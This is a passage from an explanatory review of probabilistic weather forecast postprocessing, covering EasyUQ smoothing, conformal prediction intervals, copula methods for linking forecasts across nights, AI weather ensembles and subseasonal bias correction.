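Walz and colleagues had already proposed a smoothed form, Smooth EasyUQ. It replaces each lump with a narrow bell-shaped curve (or one with heavier tails) centred on the same value, and preserves the order of the distributions. The forecaster chooses the width by scoring each past outcome against its own distribution after removing the lump at that outcome. Without this removal, a width of zero would score best, because every outcome would sit exactly on a lump.

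When Biegert and colleagues smoothed their wind forecasts, the spikes disappeared but the histogram was uneven in other ways. The CRPS hardly changed, from 0.4397 to 0.4395. They also tried joining the steps of the CDF with straight lines, which in the simulation gave a roughly flat histogram except for clusters at 0 and 1. How to smooth these distributions while keeping them calibrated is still an open problem.

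Smoothing makes rain forecasts worse because it spreads out the probability that belongs at exactly zero. At Frankfurt, it raised the one-day CRPS from 0.732 to 0.760 mm. When Walz and colleagues moved the probability of negative rainfall back to zero, the score was 0.745 mm, still worse than without smoothing. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* suggests a gentler kind of smoothing, which averages the fits to many random subsets of the archive. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the average of 100 fits to 1,000 cases each was more accurate than one fit to all 10,000.

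### Intervals with guaranteed average coverage

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the next outcome. Mariya (2026) gives the basic recipe in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*. The forecaster sorts the absolute values of m past errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the margin on each side of the new forecast is the value in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

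With 99 past errors, the 90% interval extends on each side of the forecast by the 90th smallest error, ignoring sign. If that error is 3.4°C and tonight's forecast is 2°C, the interval runs from −1.4°C to 5.4°C. If tonight's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, including its own, it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, which is exactly when the interval contains the outcome. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the forecast doesn't even have to be good, since a bad model gets wide intervals. With only eight past errors, the method would need the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

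Conformal prediction gives nearly the same result as dressing a forecast with its past errors, but it adds a small allowance for the length of the archive and a proof. The proof requires the cases, including tonight's, to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather forecasts aren't exchangeable, because errors vary with the season and days with large errors tend to follow one another. The past errors must also come from cases that the forecaster didn't use to fit the method, because a fitted method makes smaller errors on its own training data.

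Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all nights. In the orchard, where the standard deviation of the errors is 1°C on settled nights and 3°C on unsettled ones, a long archive of both gives a margin of about 3.8°C. The resulting interval contains nearly every outcome on settled nights but only 80% on unsettled ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but almost all the misses occur on unsettled nights, which are the hardest to forecast.

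Mariya found the same problem on a global scale, using 90% intervals around temperature forecasts from ECMWF's single run and from a small neural network at 2,048 grid points. The margins came from two years of past errors at each point, and over the next three years the intervals contained the observed temperature close to 90% of the time. But the share of points covered each day had roughly 3 to 10 times the variance it would have had if the points were independent. On some days the intervals failed across large areas, and after a miss at one point, another miss there the next day was more likely.

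For ECMWF's run, days with large errors across much of the grid accounted for 93–98% of the excess variation. When Mariya tried to predict those days from the season and recent errors, the standard score for intervals improved by at most 0.6%. Past errors evidently contain little information about whether today is one of the bad days. Mariya compared the forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather on a coarse grid, so coverage at an actual thermometer could differ.

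Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, use a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive. They point out that the guarantee doesn't apply to extreme days considered separately.

Conformal methods can also produce a whole distribution. A common version fits a regression line and places its past errors around the new forecast, so the distribution has nearly the same shape whatever the forecast. In the comparison by Walz and colleagues, this version did as well as EasyUQ for three-day temperature, with a CRPS of 0.731 against 0.736. For one-day rain at Frankfurt, it scored 0.850 mm against EasyUQ's 0.732, even with its negative values moved to zero. The distribution for rain should be narrow after a dry forecast and wide after a wet one.

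### Conformal isotonic regression

*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* combines the two approaches. Isotonic regression is calibrated on the cases used to fit it. If those cases could include tonight's forecast and outcome, the fit would be calibrated on a set containing tonight. Under exchangeability, tonight is no different from any other case in that set, so the distribution would be calibrated for tonight as well.

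The forecaster doesn't know tonight's outcome, but can fit the regression twice, once with an impossibly low outcome for tonight and once with an impossibly high one. The CDF fitted with the real outcome must lie between the two resulting CDFs, so the band between them is guaranteed to contain a calibrated CDF.

Suppose tonight's forecast is 3.5°C and the grower wants the chance of 3°C or less. In the five-case archive, tonight's case goes between the forecasts of 3°C and 4°C. If tonight's outcome is very low, the marks are 1, 1, 0, **1**, 1, 0, with tonight's in bold, and pooling gives tonight a probability of ⅔. If the outcome is very high, the marks are 1, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 0, and pooling gives ⅓. The band runs from ⅓ to ⅔, while ordinary EasyUQ gives ½.

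The calibration guarantee holds even if higher forecasts don't go with higher outcomes, because pooling produces calibrated probabilities on the archive either way. If that order assumption is wrong, the distributions are less informative. The guarantee is also stronger than the one for standard conformal distributions, because it includes threshold calibration, not only the right coverage on average. However, it requires exchangeability, which raises difficulties for weather.

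A user also needs one CDF rather than a band. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* suggests

F = u − u²/2 + l²/2,

where l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band at each threshold. This choice minimises the worst loss in Brier score from not knowing which edge is right. In the example it gives ½. The guarantee covers the band and not this particular curve, so it is useful only when the band is thin. The paper proves that the expected thickness is at most 14 × n^(−1/6), but this limit stays above 1, the greatest possible thickness, until the archive has about 7.5 million cases.

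Real bands can be much thinner than that limit. In the paper's tests on one-day temperature forecasts at 35 central European stations, with the ensemble average as the single forecast, the bands were mostly thin and the distributions chosen from them were well calibrated. Conformal isotonic regression scored about the same as the version based on a regression line, but a line already suits temperature.

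The paper also tests a conformal version of the analog method, which sorts past forecasts into groups of similar values and uses the outcomes from the group that contains tonight's forecast. It produces a band that is guaranteed to contain an auto-calibrated distribution. This is the strictest guarantee of the three methods, but its CRPS was slightly worse than the others'.

At one station, the isotonic band was thickest when the forecast was unusually warm or cold, because the archive had few similar cases to pool. Its thickness had little relation to the CRPS. A thick band means that the probabilities themselves are based on little evidence, which is separate from the uncertainty about tonight's temperature shown by a wide distribution.

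## What does an ensemble provide that one corrected run does not?

An ensemble can show that one night is harder to forecast than another with the same forecast value, and its average is usually more accurate than a single run. Its members also show which outcomes tend to occur together, such as frost on several nights in a row. Postprocessing can turn a single run into good probabilities for one place and hour, often nearly as good as an ensemble's for the first few days. Probabilities for combinations of places or hours require information from outside that run.

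### Why the same forecast can be more or less certain

In the orchard example, the model forecast 2°C for both a settled night and an unsettled one, but its errors were three times as large on the unsettled night. This can happen because errors in the starting state grow faster in some weather patterns than in others. Error growth also depends on the starting value in the calculator rule that replaces x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x). After one step, a starting difference of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0004 between 0.50 and 0.51 but grows to 0.031 between 0.10 and 0.11.

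An area of high pressure can keep the same air over a valley for days, so small errors in the starting state hardly affect the forecast minimum temperature. If a front is due around midnight, a few hours' difference in its timing can decide whether the night is clear and cold or cloudy and mild. A single run might give 2°C for either night. An ensemble's members might range from 1°C to 3°C on the first night and from −4°C to 8°C on the second, so the forecaster would know to issue a wider distribution for the second.

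### The value of the average

The ensemble's average is useful too. Members agree on the predictable features of the weather and differ on the rest, so averaging them cancels much of the unpredictable part. To see how much this can help, suppose the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, and let r be the correlation between a single member and the outcome. After regression on the average of M members, the remaining error variance, as a fraction of the climatological variance, is

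1 − r² / (r + (1 − r)/M).

With r = 0.5 and a climatological standard deviation of 4°C, the forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 3.46°C for one run, 3.27°C for two, 2.95°C for ten and 2.86°C for fifty. More members can't bring it below 2.83°C, and the second member provides about 30% of the possible reduction. At short lead times, averaging helps less than this formula implies, because centres start their main run from the best available analysis, which initially makes it more accurate than a typical member.

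For medium-range temperature forecasts, *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation* (2003) estimated that the ensemble average was about four times as useful as the spread at short lead times and roughly 100 times as useful at the longest. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* (2003) found that the spread was related to the size of errors, but that using it didn't improve forecasts on new data. Linear regression that ignored the spread did better than simply rescaling the spread. These results come from ensembles of more than twenty years ago, but they suggest that the orchard's threefold difference in spread may be unusually favourable to ensembles.

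### How close does a corrected single run come?

Walz and colleagues also compared EasyUQ with ECMWF's ensemble, using the upper-air temperatures and Frankfurt rain from their test against a normal distribution. The temperatures came from WeatherBench, a public benchmark. For both quantities, they trained EasyUQ on seven or eight years of forecasts from ECMWF's high-resolution single run and tested it on the next two years. The table gives the average CRPS, in °C for temperature and millimetres for rain.

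| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days | Temperature, 5 days | Rain, 1 day | Rain, 3 days | Rain, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.412 | 1.686 |
| Single run with EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 0.876 | 1.001 |
| Ensemble, uncorrected | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.856 | 0.981 |

For temperature, EasyUQ provided 87% of the ensemble's improvement over the uncorrected single run at three days ahead and 77% at five. For rain, it beat the ensemble one and two days ahead and fell slightly behind after that. The ensemble's remaining advantage requires much more computing power. Walz and colleagues note that an ensemble typically takes 10 to 15 times as much as a single run, even though each member uses a coarser grid.

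The comparison favours the single run, however, because Walz and colleagues corrected it but not the ensemble. This matters most at weather stations, where a model's local errors are large. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013) corrected ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature in Berlin one day ahead, and the CRPS fell from 1.21 to 0.90. A service that can run an ensemble can also correct it, so it is fairer to compare a corrected run with a corrected ensemble.

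Landry and colleagues came close to that comparison with an archive of ten-member ECMWF forecasts, made twice a week for dates from 1998 to 2017. They gave a neural network one member, then progressively more, and corrected the forecasts in every case. Accuracy rose sharply with the second member, at one and two days ahead. Each further member seemed to help less, and extra members helped more at two days than at one. With a single member, the network had to start from the average size of past errors, but with two it could use the difference between them as a first measure of the day's spread. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a better average from the benefit of knowing the spread.

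*Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) also corrected both a single run, from ECMWF's AI model, and a physics-based ensemble. Early in the forecast period, the two had similar CRPS values for temperature and dew point. The two forecasts came from different models, and a more accurate model can make up for having only one run, so this doesn't contradict Landry and colleagues' result.

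### Correcting an AI run or perturbing it

An AI weather model takes so little computing to run that users can make their own ensemble instead of correcting a single run. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared the two approaches using Pangu-Weather. They corrected its forecasts for Europe with EasyUQ and with a neural network that outputs a normal distribution, both trained on data from 2018 to 2021.

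They also made three 50-member ensembles by changing Pangu-Weather's starting state. One used random noise, and another used the perturbed starting states from ECMWF's ensemble. For the third, they took the difference between two past weather maps from the same month in different years, scaled it down and added it to the current map. This difference has connected areas of warmer or colder air, as real weather does, whereas random noise changes each grid point separately.

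The table gives the average CRPS in 2022 for near-ground temperature, in °C, and for the west–east component of the wind, in metres per second.

| Forecast | Temperature, 6–48 hours | Temperature, 2–5 days | Temperature, over 5 days | Wind, 6–48 hours | Wind, over 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| One Pangu run with EasyUQ | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
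| One Pangu run with a network | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 1.68 |
| 50 Pangu runs, past-weather differences | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 1.59 |
| 50 Pangu runs, random noise | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.51 | 0.71 | 2.31 |
| 50 Pangu runs, ECMWF's starting states | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 2.09 |

Correcting one run worked best for the first two days, but ECMWF's ensemble was better beyond five days. The Pangu ensemble based on past weather also outperformed the corrected runs at long lead times, although its spread near the ground was too narrow. Its advantage probably came from averaging its members, which helps even when the spread is wrong. Pangu-Weather forecast poorly from ECMWF's starting states, probably because they differ systematically from its training data.

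The comparison also gave the corrected runs two advantages. Bülte and colleagues didn't correct ECMWF's ensemble, because downloading a long enough archive took too long, and they measured accuracy against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that Pangu-Weather was trained on. When they repeated the experiment with FourCastNet, a less accurate AI model, their correction methods beat ECMWF's ensemble only for temperature and only up to about two days ahead.

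### AI ensembles and the cost of many runs

Newer AI models produce ensembles directly and need very little computing for each extra member. When ECMWF launched its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, in July 2025, it said the system used about a thousandth of the energy of its physics-based ensemble. Google DeepMind reported that GenCast, its 2023 ensemble model, took about eight minutes on one AI chip to make a 15-day forecast for one member, and that many members could run in parallel. The company's WeatherNext 2, from November 2025, takes less than a minute. Training also needs less computing than it did. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a 51-member system trained on at most two GPUs at a time. The system's CRPS for temperature near the ground was 0.85 ten days ahead, against 0.91 for GenCast, and the two were about equal for wind.

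ECMWF trained its AI ensemble on a version of the CRPS. During training, the model makes several forecasts from the same starting state, each with different random noise, and learns to turn the noise into realistic differences between members. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) describes the resulting forecasts as competitive with or better than those of the physics-based ensemble. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles' uncorrected wind forecasts at weather stations and found that, in three regions, the physics-based ensemble was better at substantially more stations than the AI ensemble was, at every lead time.

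An ensemble such as AIFS ENS still has drawbacks. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), its members start from the analyses that ECMWF makes for its physics-based system, so runs that need little computing still depend on a system that needs much more. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes the operational version as having grid points about 28 km apart, compared with about 4 km for the single GRAF run that Hamill used for hourly rain. Storing fifty members also takes fifty times the disk space of one.

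Saving computing power is therefore no longer a strong reason to use a single global run. Correcting one still makes sense if it has much finer detail than any available ensemble, or if it is the only forecast with a long archive. Otherwise, a service would usually do better to use an ensemble and correct it. AI ensembles need correction too. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) reports that both of ECMWF's operational ensembles are often biased and poorly calibrated. *Xaurora* (2026) describes another AI ensemble whose spread was too narrow, especially at short lead times. Widening it improved the CRPS by up to 15% for temperature near the ground.

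### Frost on three nights

Suppose a grower has enough heating fuel for two nights, and the forecast gives a 20% chance of frost on each of the next three. If the nights are independent, the chance of frost on all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the uncertainty is about whether a single mass of cold air will reach the valley and stay there, the three nights will freeze together or not at all, and the chance of three frosts is 20%.

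| How the nights are related | Frost on all three | Frost on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 49% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between nights | 5% | 39% |
| All freeze or none does | 20% | 20% |

The middle row assumes that the three temperatures have a joint normal distribution. If fuel for a third night costs 3% of the value of the crop it would save, the grower should buy it in the last two rows but not in the first. The grower can't determine which row is true from the separate forecasts, because each night has a 20% chance of frost in every row and all three forecasts could be perfectly calibrated in any of them.

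Forecast errors close together in time tend to be related. In *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019) studied hourly forecasts from a Met Office ensemble. At Heathrow Airport, errors at neighbouring hours were always positively correlated. Around midday, an hour's error was significantly related only to errors in the previous four or five hours, but in the early morning the relation could extend back 27 hours. A fixed correlation for all hours would therefore be wrong much of the time. For daily forecasts, Schuhen and colleagues expect the relation to last a few days.

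With an ensemble, the forecaster can estimate the chance of frost on all three nights by counting the members that have frost on all three. If ten of 50 members have frost each night, the estimate is 20% when they are the same ten every night and lower when they are not. The same method works for combinations of places or weather variables, such as heavy rain over several tributaries of a river, or rain and freezing temperatures on the same road.

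Postprocessing can destroy this information. Correcting each night separately produces three distributions with no link between them, even if the original forecasts came from an ensemble. Estimating one joint distribution for all the forecast quantities is rarely practical. Schefzik and colleagues give the example of five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid, with ten heights and 72 lead times, which comes to 900 million quantities.

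### Ensemble copula coupling

A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the CDFs for the three nights, the joint CDF is

F(y₁, y₂, y₃) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂), F₃(y₃)),

where C is the copula. For independent nights, C multiplies its three inputs. For nights that freeze together or not at all, it takes the smallest of them. With all three inputs at 0.2, these give the 0.8% and 20% from the table. A theorem published by Sklar in 1959 guarantees that every joint distribution can take this form, so forecasters can correct the separate distributions first and add the copula afterwards.

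Ensemble copula coupling takes the copula from the raw ensemble. It has three steps:

1. Correct the forecast for each night, place and variable separately.
2. From each corrected distribution, take as many values as the ensemble has members, usually at evenly spaced quantiles.
3. Give these values to the members in the same order as their raw forecasts. The member that was coldest on a given night gets the coldest corrected value for that night, the second coldest gets the next, and so on.

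The table shows an invented five-member ensemble that is too warm. The values taken from the corrected distributions are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5°C for the first night, −2, 1, 2, 4 and 6°C for the second, and −1, 1, 3, 4 and 6°C for the third.

| Member | Raw forecasts for nights 1, 2 and 3 (°C) | After coupling (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 2 | −1, −2, −1 |
| B | 5, 6, 4 | 3, 6, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
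| D | 6, 5, 7 | 5, 4, 6 |
| E | 4, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |

No raw member has a frost. After correction, one member in five has a frost each night, and it is always member A, so the chance of three frosts is 20%. If a different member had been the coldest each night, the chance of frost each night would still be 20%, but no member would have three frosts.

Schefzik and colleagues tested the method on two-day forecasts for Berlin, Hamburg and Frankfurt. They used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities by measuring the distance between sets of values. For air pressure, the score fell from 1.478 for the raw ensemble to 1.473 after separate corrections and 1.428 after coupling, so nearly all of the improvement came from restoring the links between cities. For temperature, coupling changed the score only from 1.929 to 1.927, because the errors had little correlation at distances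 of 250 to 400 km. Coupling made a clear difference at shorter distances. On a map of temperatures over Germany, values drawn separately for each grid point looked speckled, and coupling restored the smooth regional differences of the raw forecasts.

The method requires almost no extra computing, but it copies any mistakes in how the raw ensemble links places and times. It also can't produce more scenarios than the ensemble has members. With 50 members, the smallest nonzero probability it can give for any combination of outcomes is 2%, which is too coarse for a grower who would act at a probability of 1%.

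### The Schaake shuffle

Someone with only a single run has no members to copy. The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, borrows the pattern from past observations instead. For the three nights, a forecaster would:

1. Correct the single run separately for each night and take, say, 50 evenly spaced values from each distribution.
2. Choose 50 past dates from a similar time of year, and look up the minimum temperatures observed on that night and the next two.
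3. Rank the 50 observations for each night from coldest to warmest.
4. Put the corrected values in the same order. If one past sequence had the coldest first night and the third-coldest second night, the matching scenario gets the coldest value for the first night and the third-coldest for the second.

The past dates don't need to have had frost, because only the ranking of their temperatures matters. The forecaster can also make more scenarios by using more dates, if the record is long enough. Past observations include local effects that an ensemble's grid may miss, such as cold air settling in the same two valleys.

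The basic shuffle uses the same pattern regardless of today's weather. If cold spells at this time of year usually last several days, it links the three nights strongly even when the forecast shows only a brief cold shower tomorrow. Past nights also resemble one another partly because of weather that today's forecast already accounts for, so the remaining errors may be less strongly linked than the observations are. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) describes versions that choose the dates more carefully. One picks dates whose forecasts resemble today's, and another picks dates whose observations best match today's corrected distributions.

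Forecasters can also combine ensembles and historical records with AI forecasts. Bülte and colleagues suggest correcting a single AI run at each grid point, then arranging the values in the same rank order as the members of a physics-based ensemble. Other researchers train networks to produce consistent scenarios directly. *STIPP* (2026) does this for stations in the French Alps. Its scenarios are consistent across hours as well as places, whereas earlier networks of this kind treated each lead time separately.

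### Checking several forecasts at once

A flat PIT histogram for each night doesn't show whether the forecast has the right correlation between nights. Suppose the temperature on each of three nights follows N(2, 2²), exactly as forecast, but the three errors are always equal. A forecaster who assumes independence would expect the three-night average to have a standard deviation of 1.15°C, but it is actually 2°C. The forecaster's 90% interval for the average would contain only 66% of outcomes, even though the interval for each night would contain 90%.

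Forecasters can detect this by using a pre-rank function to turn the values into one number, such as their average, and making a PIT histogram for that number. The average is sensitive to errors that move together, while other functions measure the spread between values or the similarity of neighbouring ones. Each can miss faults that another would reveal, so a flat histogram for one function doesn't prove that the joint forecast is calibrated.

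In *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026), Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues use these checks during training as well as afterwards. They add to the training score a penalty that grows as the histogram for a chosen function becomes less flat. They also propose a function that measures outcomes along the directions in which the forecast values vary most together. In simulations, it revealed faulty links that several other functions did not.

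On 18 datasets, training with the penalty substantially improved calibration for the chosen functions without reducing accuracy. Baran and Mihalina's penalty on wide intervals encouraged overconfidence, but a penalty on uneven histograms shouldn't, because the true distribution gives a flat histogram. The datasets were general regression problems rather than weather forecasts, so the benefit for weather is untested.

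### Six hours of rain from hourly forecasts

If someone needs only one kind of combination, a network can learn it from past cases without an ensemble. Hamill (2026) does this for total rain over six hours in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*. Suppose each of six hours has a 30% chance of rain. The chance of any rain is 88% if the hours are independent, but only 30% if it will rain in all of them or none. Hughes and Sangster (1979), cited by Hamill, found that successive periods of rain were closer to independent in the warm season than in the cold season, so no single correction works all year.

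The new network starts from the hourly distributions that Hamill's earlier network made from a single GRAF run. It also uses information about the run's rain pattern within about 30 km, including how much the rainy areas overlap from one hour to the next. Rainfall is likely to be more strongly linked from hour to hour in a broad rainy area that stays in place than in scattered showers. One part of the network processes the six hours in order, and the rest combines its result with the season, time of day and terrain. The network outputs a chance of no rain and a mixture of three gamma distributions for the amount.

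Hamill trained the network on the first nine days of each month of 2025 and tested it from the twelfth day onward. As a baseline, Hamill drew 50 random amounts from each of the hourly distributions the network used and added them up as if the hours were independent. Twelve hours ahead, when the baseline gave a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm, that much rain fell only about 77% of the time. When the network gave a 90% chance, it fell about 90% of the time.

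The network had higher Brier skill than the baseline at all 12 lead times and all three thresholds tested. At the 0.25 mm threshold, its advantage grew from 0.029 at six hours to 0.063 at 72 hours. The 72-hour figure is somewhat optimistic, because the first network Hamill trained for that lead time did poorly and Hamill replaced it with one of the best of five. Hamill also chose parts of the design using the 2025 test data. The network ranked wetter cases above drier ones about as well as the baseline did, so most of its advantage came from better calibration. It was too cautious when forecasting more than 10 mm 48 hours ahead, where events it gave an 80% chance happened 88% of the time.

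Each network predicts only the quantity it was trained to predict. A user who wants 12-hour totals needs another network, and neither would give the chance that two neighbouring valleys both get heavy rain. Hamill lists the lack of scenarios as a limitation, because some river forecasts need a complete sequence of rainfall to calculate how much water will reach the river and when.

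## Which forecast errors can statistical correction remove, and which can it not?

Statistical correction can remove errors that repeat in recognisable circumstances, because past forecasts and outcomes show how large those errors usually are. Other errors change from day to day and cannot be anticipated from the predictors. Correction can only make the forecast distribution wide enough to allow for them.

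### Errors that repeat

The examples in this table are invented, but each type of error is common.

| Error | What the archive shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Forecast lows are 1°C too warm on average | Subtract 1°C |
| Seasonal bias | Forecasts are 2°C too warm in January and 2°C too cold in July | Let the correction change with the date |
| Exaggerated swings | When the forecast is 6°C below normal, the outcome averages 3°C below | Halve each departure from normal |
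| Damped swings | When the forecast is 2°C below normal, the outcome averages 3°C below | Multiply each departure by 1.5 |
| Wrong spread | Intervals meant to hold 90% of outcomes hold 70% | Widen them by about 60%, if errors are normal |
| Grid cell and station differ | A valley station is 3°C colder than its grid cell on clear nights | Correct that station according to the forecast cloud cover |

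A correction has to account for the conditions that an error depends on. If a model's seasonal biases cancel over the year, subtracting its annual average error changes nothing. The archive of past forecasts also has to be long enough to estimate the bias. If errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, the average of 50 independent errors is uncertain by about 0.3°C, so a forecaster couldn't reliably detect a bias of 0.2°C.

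### Probabilistic Bias Correction

Repeating errors matter especially in forecasts for several weeks ahead, because small errors at each time step have longer to build up. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, tested a correction method on forecasts of weekly weather for days 19–25 and 26–32. Their method, PBC for short, starts from an ensemble and corrects its probabilities rather than its temperatures or rainfall amounts:

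1. At each grid point, divide the observed climate for the time of year into five equally likely ranges, such as the coldest fifth of weeks, the next coldest and so on. The share of ensemble members below each of the four boundaries gives four points on the forecast CDF.
2. For each boundary, compare past forecast probabilities with how often the outcome fell below it. Use the past 20 years and only dates within 14, 28 or 35 days of the same time of year, whichever window scored best over the last three years. Subtract the average difference from the new forecast.
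3. Separately, use regression to predict whether the outcome will fall below each boundary. The predictors are the ensemble's probability, the frequency over the past 20 years and the observed weather in two recent weeks.
4. If either correction produces a CDF that falls where it should rise, repair it with isotonic regression. Then average the two.

Suppose that at some place the ensemble has given the coldest fifth of weeks an average probability of 30%, but such weeks occurred only 20% of the time. Step 2 subtracts 10 percentage points, so a new forecast of 35% becomes 25%. The repair in step 4 improves the score whatever the outcome. If the probabilities at two neighbouring boundaries are 45% and 40%, isotonic regression replaces both with 42.5%. The sum of the two Brier scores then falls whether the outcome is below both boundaries, above both or between them.

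Guan and colleagues measured skill by adding up the Brier scores at the four boundaries between the fifths and comparing the total with that of a climatological forecast, which gives each fifth a 20% chance. For temperature and pressure over 2016–2024, ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble did worse than the climatological forecast, while the corrected version did better.

ECMWF already makes a simpler correction. It counts how many ensemble members fall between boundaries taken from the model's reforecasts instead of from observations. If the model is always 2°C too warm, the boundary of its coldest fifth is also 2°C too warm, so the bias cancels. The table shows PBC's gain in skill over ECMWF's correction and over two AI-based systems, with ranges covering the two forecast weeks.

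| Compared with | Temperature | Pressure | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its usual correction, 2016–2024 | 26–38% higher | 16–33% higher | From near zero to positive |
| ECMWF's AI ensemble, 2025 | Tripled in the later week | Doubled in the later week | Tripled in the earlier week |
| PoET, a neural network that had already corrected the physics-based ensemble, 2024 | 5–7% higher | 15–24% higher | 70–96% higher |

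The method also improved on ECMWF's usual correction in 98% of grid cells for rain and around 90% for temperature and pressure. To imitate real use, Guan and colleagues retrained it for each day with only the data available by then. These results are strong evidence that both physics-based and AI forecasts contain errors that a fairly simple method can learn.

But the percentages are large partly because the original skill was small; a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a 100% gain. Some of the gain may come from the recent observations in step 3, which add information instead of correcting the ensemble. The published comparisons test only the complete method, so they don't show how much. The forecasts are for weekly values in grid cells about 170 km from north to south, so the results don't show how well the method would correct forecasts for a particular station. The method could take a single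 run as input, with probabilities of 0 or 1, but Guan and colleagues used only ensembles.

They also scored forecasts for 543 floods and found positive skill in each of three years, while ECMWF's forecasts usually did worse than climatology. This test is weaker evidence than the scores for all weeks because it included only weeks when a flood began, which favours any method that raises the probability of heavy rain.

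### The AI Weather Quest

The same team entered ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition that began in 2025. Every week, teams submit probabilities for the same five ranges of temperature, pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead. Because the outcomes are still unknown, teams can't tune their methods to the test data, as researchers can when they study past years.

The team's entry, MicroDuet, used PBC on the physics-based ensemble for rain, PBC on PoET's output for pressure, and an equal mixture of the two for temperature. From September to November 2025 it came first for every variable both three and four weeks ahead. The corrected rain forecasts of all six national and international centres in the comparison did worse than climatology. An average of the six did better, and MicroDuet had twice that average's skill at three weeks and three times its skill at four.

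MicroDuet also led at both lead times from December to February, though ECMWF (2026) described the top of the leaderboard as close. A team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China came second for forecasts three weeks ahead. The team's addition for rain took fewer than 100 lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, compared the leading entries with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts over both periods. MicroDuet was significantly better for all variables and lead times. The best entry that used no physics-based forecasts had a clear advantage only for rain. Two of the ECMWF scientists who wrote this analysis also co-wrote the PBC paper, but the rules and scores are public. A more important limitation is that the 26 weeks cover only one autumn and one winter.

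The team's forecasts were poor the following spring, between March and May 2026, because of a problem with input data, according to its entry on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page lists three other teams as the top scorers who presented their work for that period. A correction that works on good data can still fail in daily use if its inputs arrive late or damaged.

Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* that only postprocessing had improved on physics-based forecasts of temperature and pressure. After the first full year, ECMWF (2026) again stressed postprocessing, along with the benefit of combining several models.

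The number of entries that beat climatology rose during the year, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that much of the increase came from new entries. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable. Talib and colleagues had at first taken the increase as a sign that teams were improving their systems.

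### The limit set by the predictors

How much correction can achieve depends on how closely the original forecasts are related to the outcomes. Suppose the forecast X and the outcome Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Express each as a number of standard deviations from its own mean, and call the results x and y. The outcome then splits into two parts:

y = ρx + e.

The first part is what the forecast predicts. The remainder, e, is uncorrelated with x, and for jointly normal variables this means that x contains no information about e at all. Since y has a variance of 1 and ρx has a variance of ρ², the variance of e must be 1 − ρ². If the outcome's climatological standard deviation is σ, the best corrected forecast therefore has a standard deviation of

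σ√(1 − ρ²).

No formula applied to the same forecast value can correctly give a narrower distribution. In the table, σ and the standard deviation of the model's forecasts are both 5°C. The middle columns are for a day when the model forecasts 10°C below normal.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation after correction | Corrected mean | Chance of 10°C or more below normal | Average CRPS improvement over climatology |
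|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2°C | 9°C below normal | 32% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 3.6°C | 7°C below normal | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 4.3°C | 5°C below normal | 12% | 13% |
| 0 | 5°C | Normal | 2% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, correction narrows the distribution by only 13%. The model's swings are the right size in every row, but correction still shrinks them because part of each swing is error.

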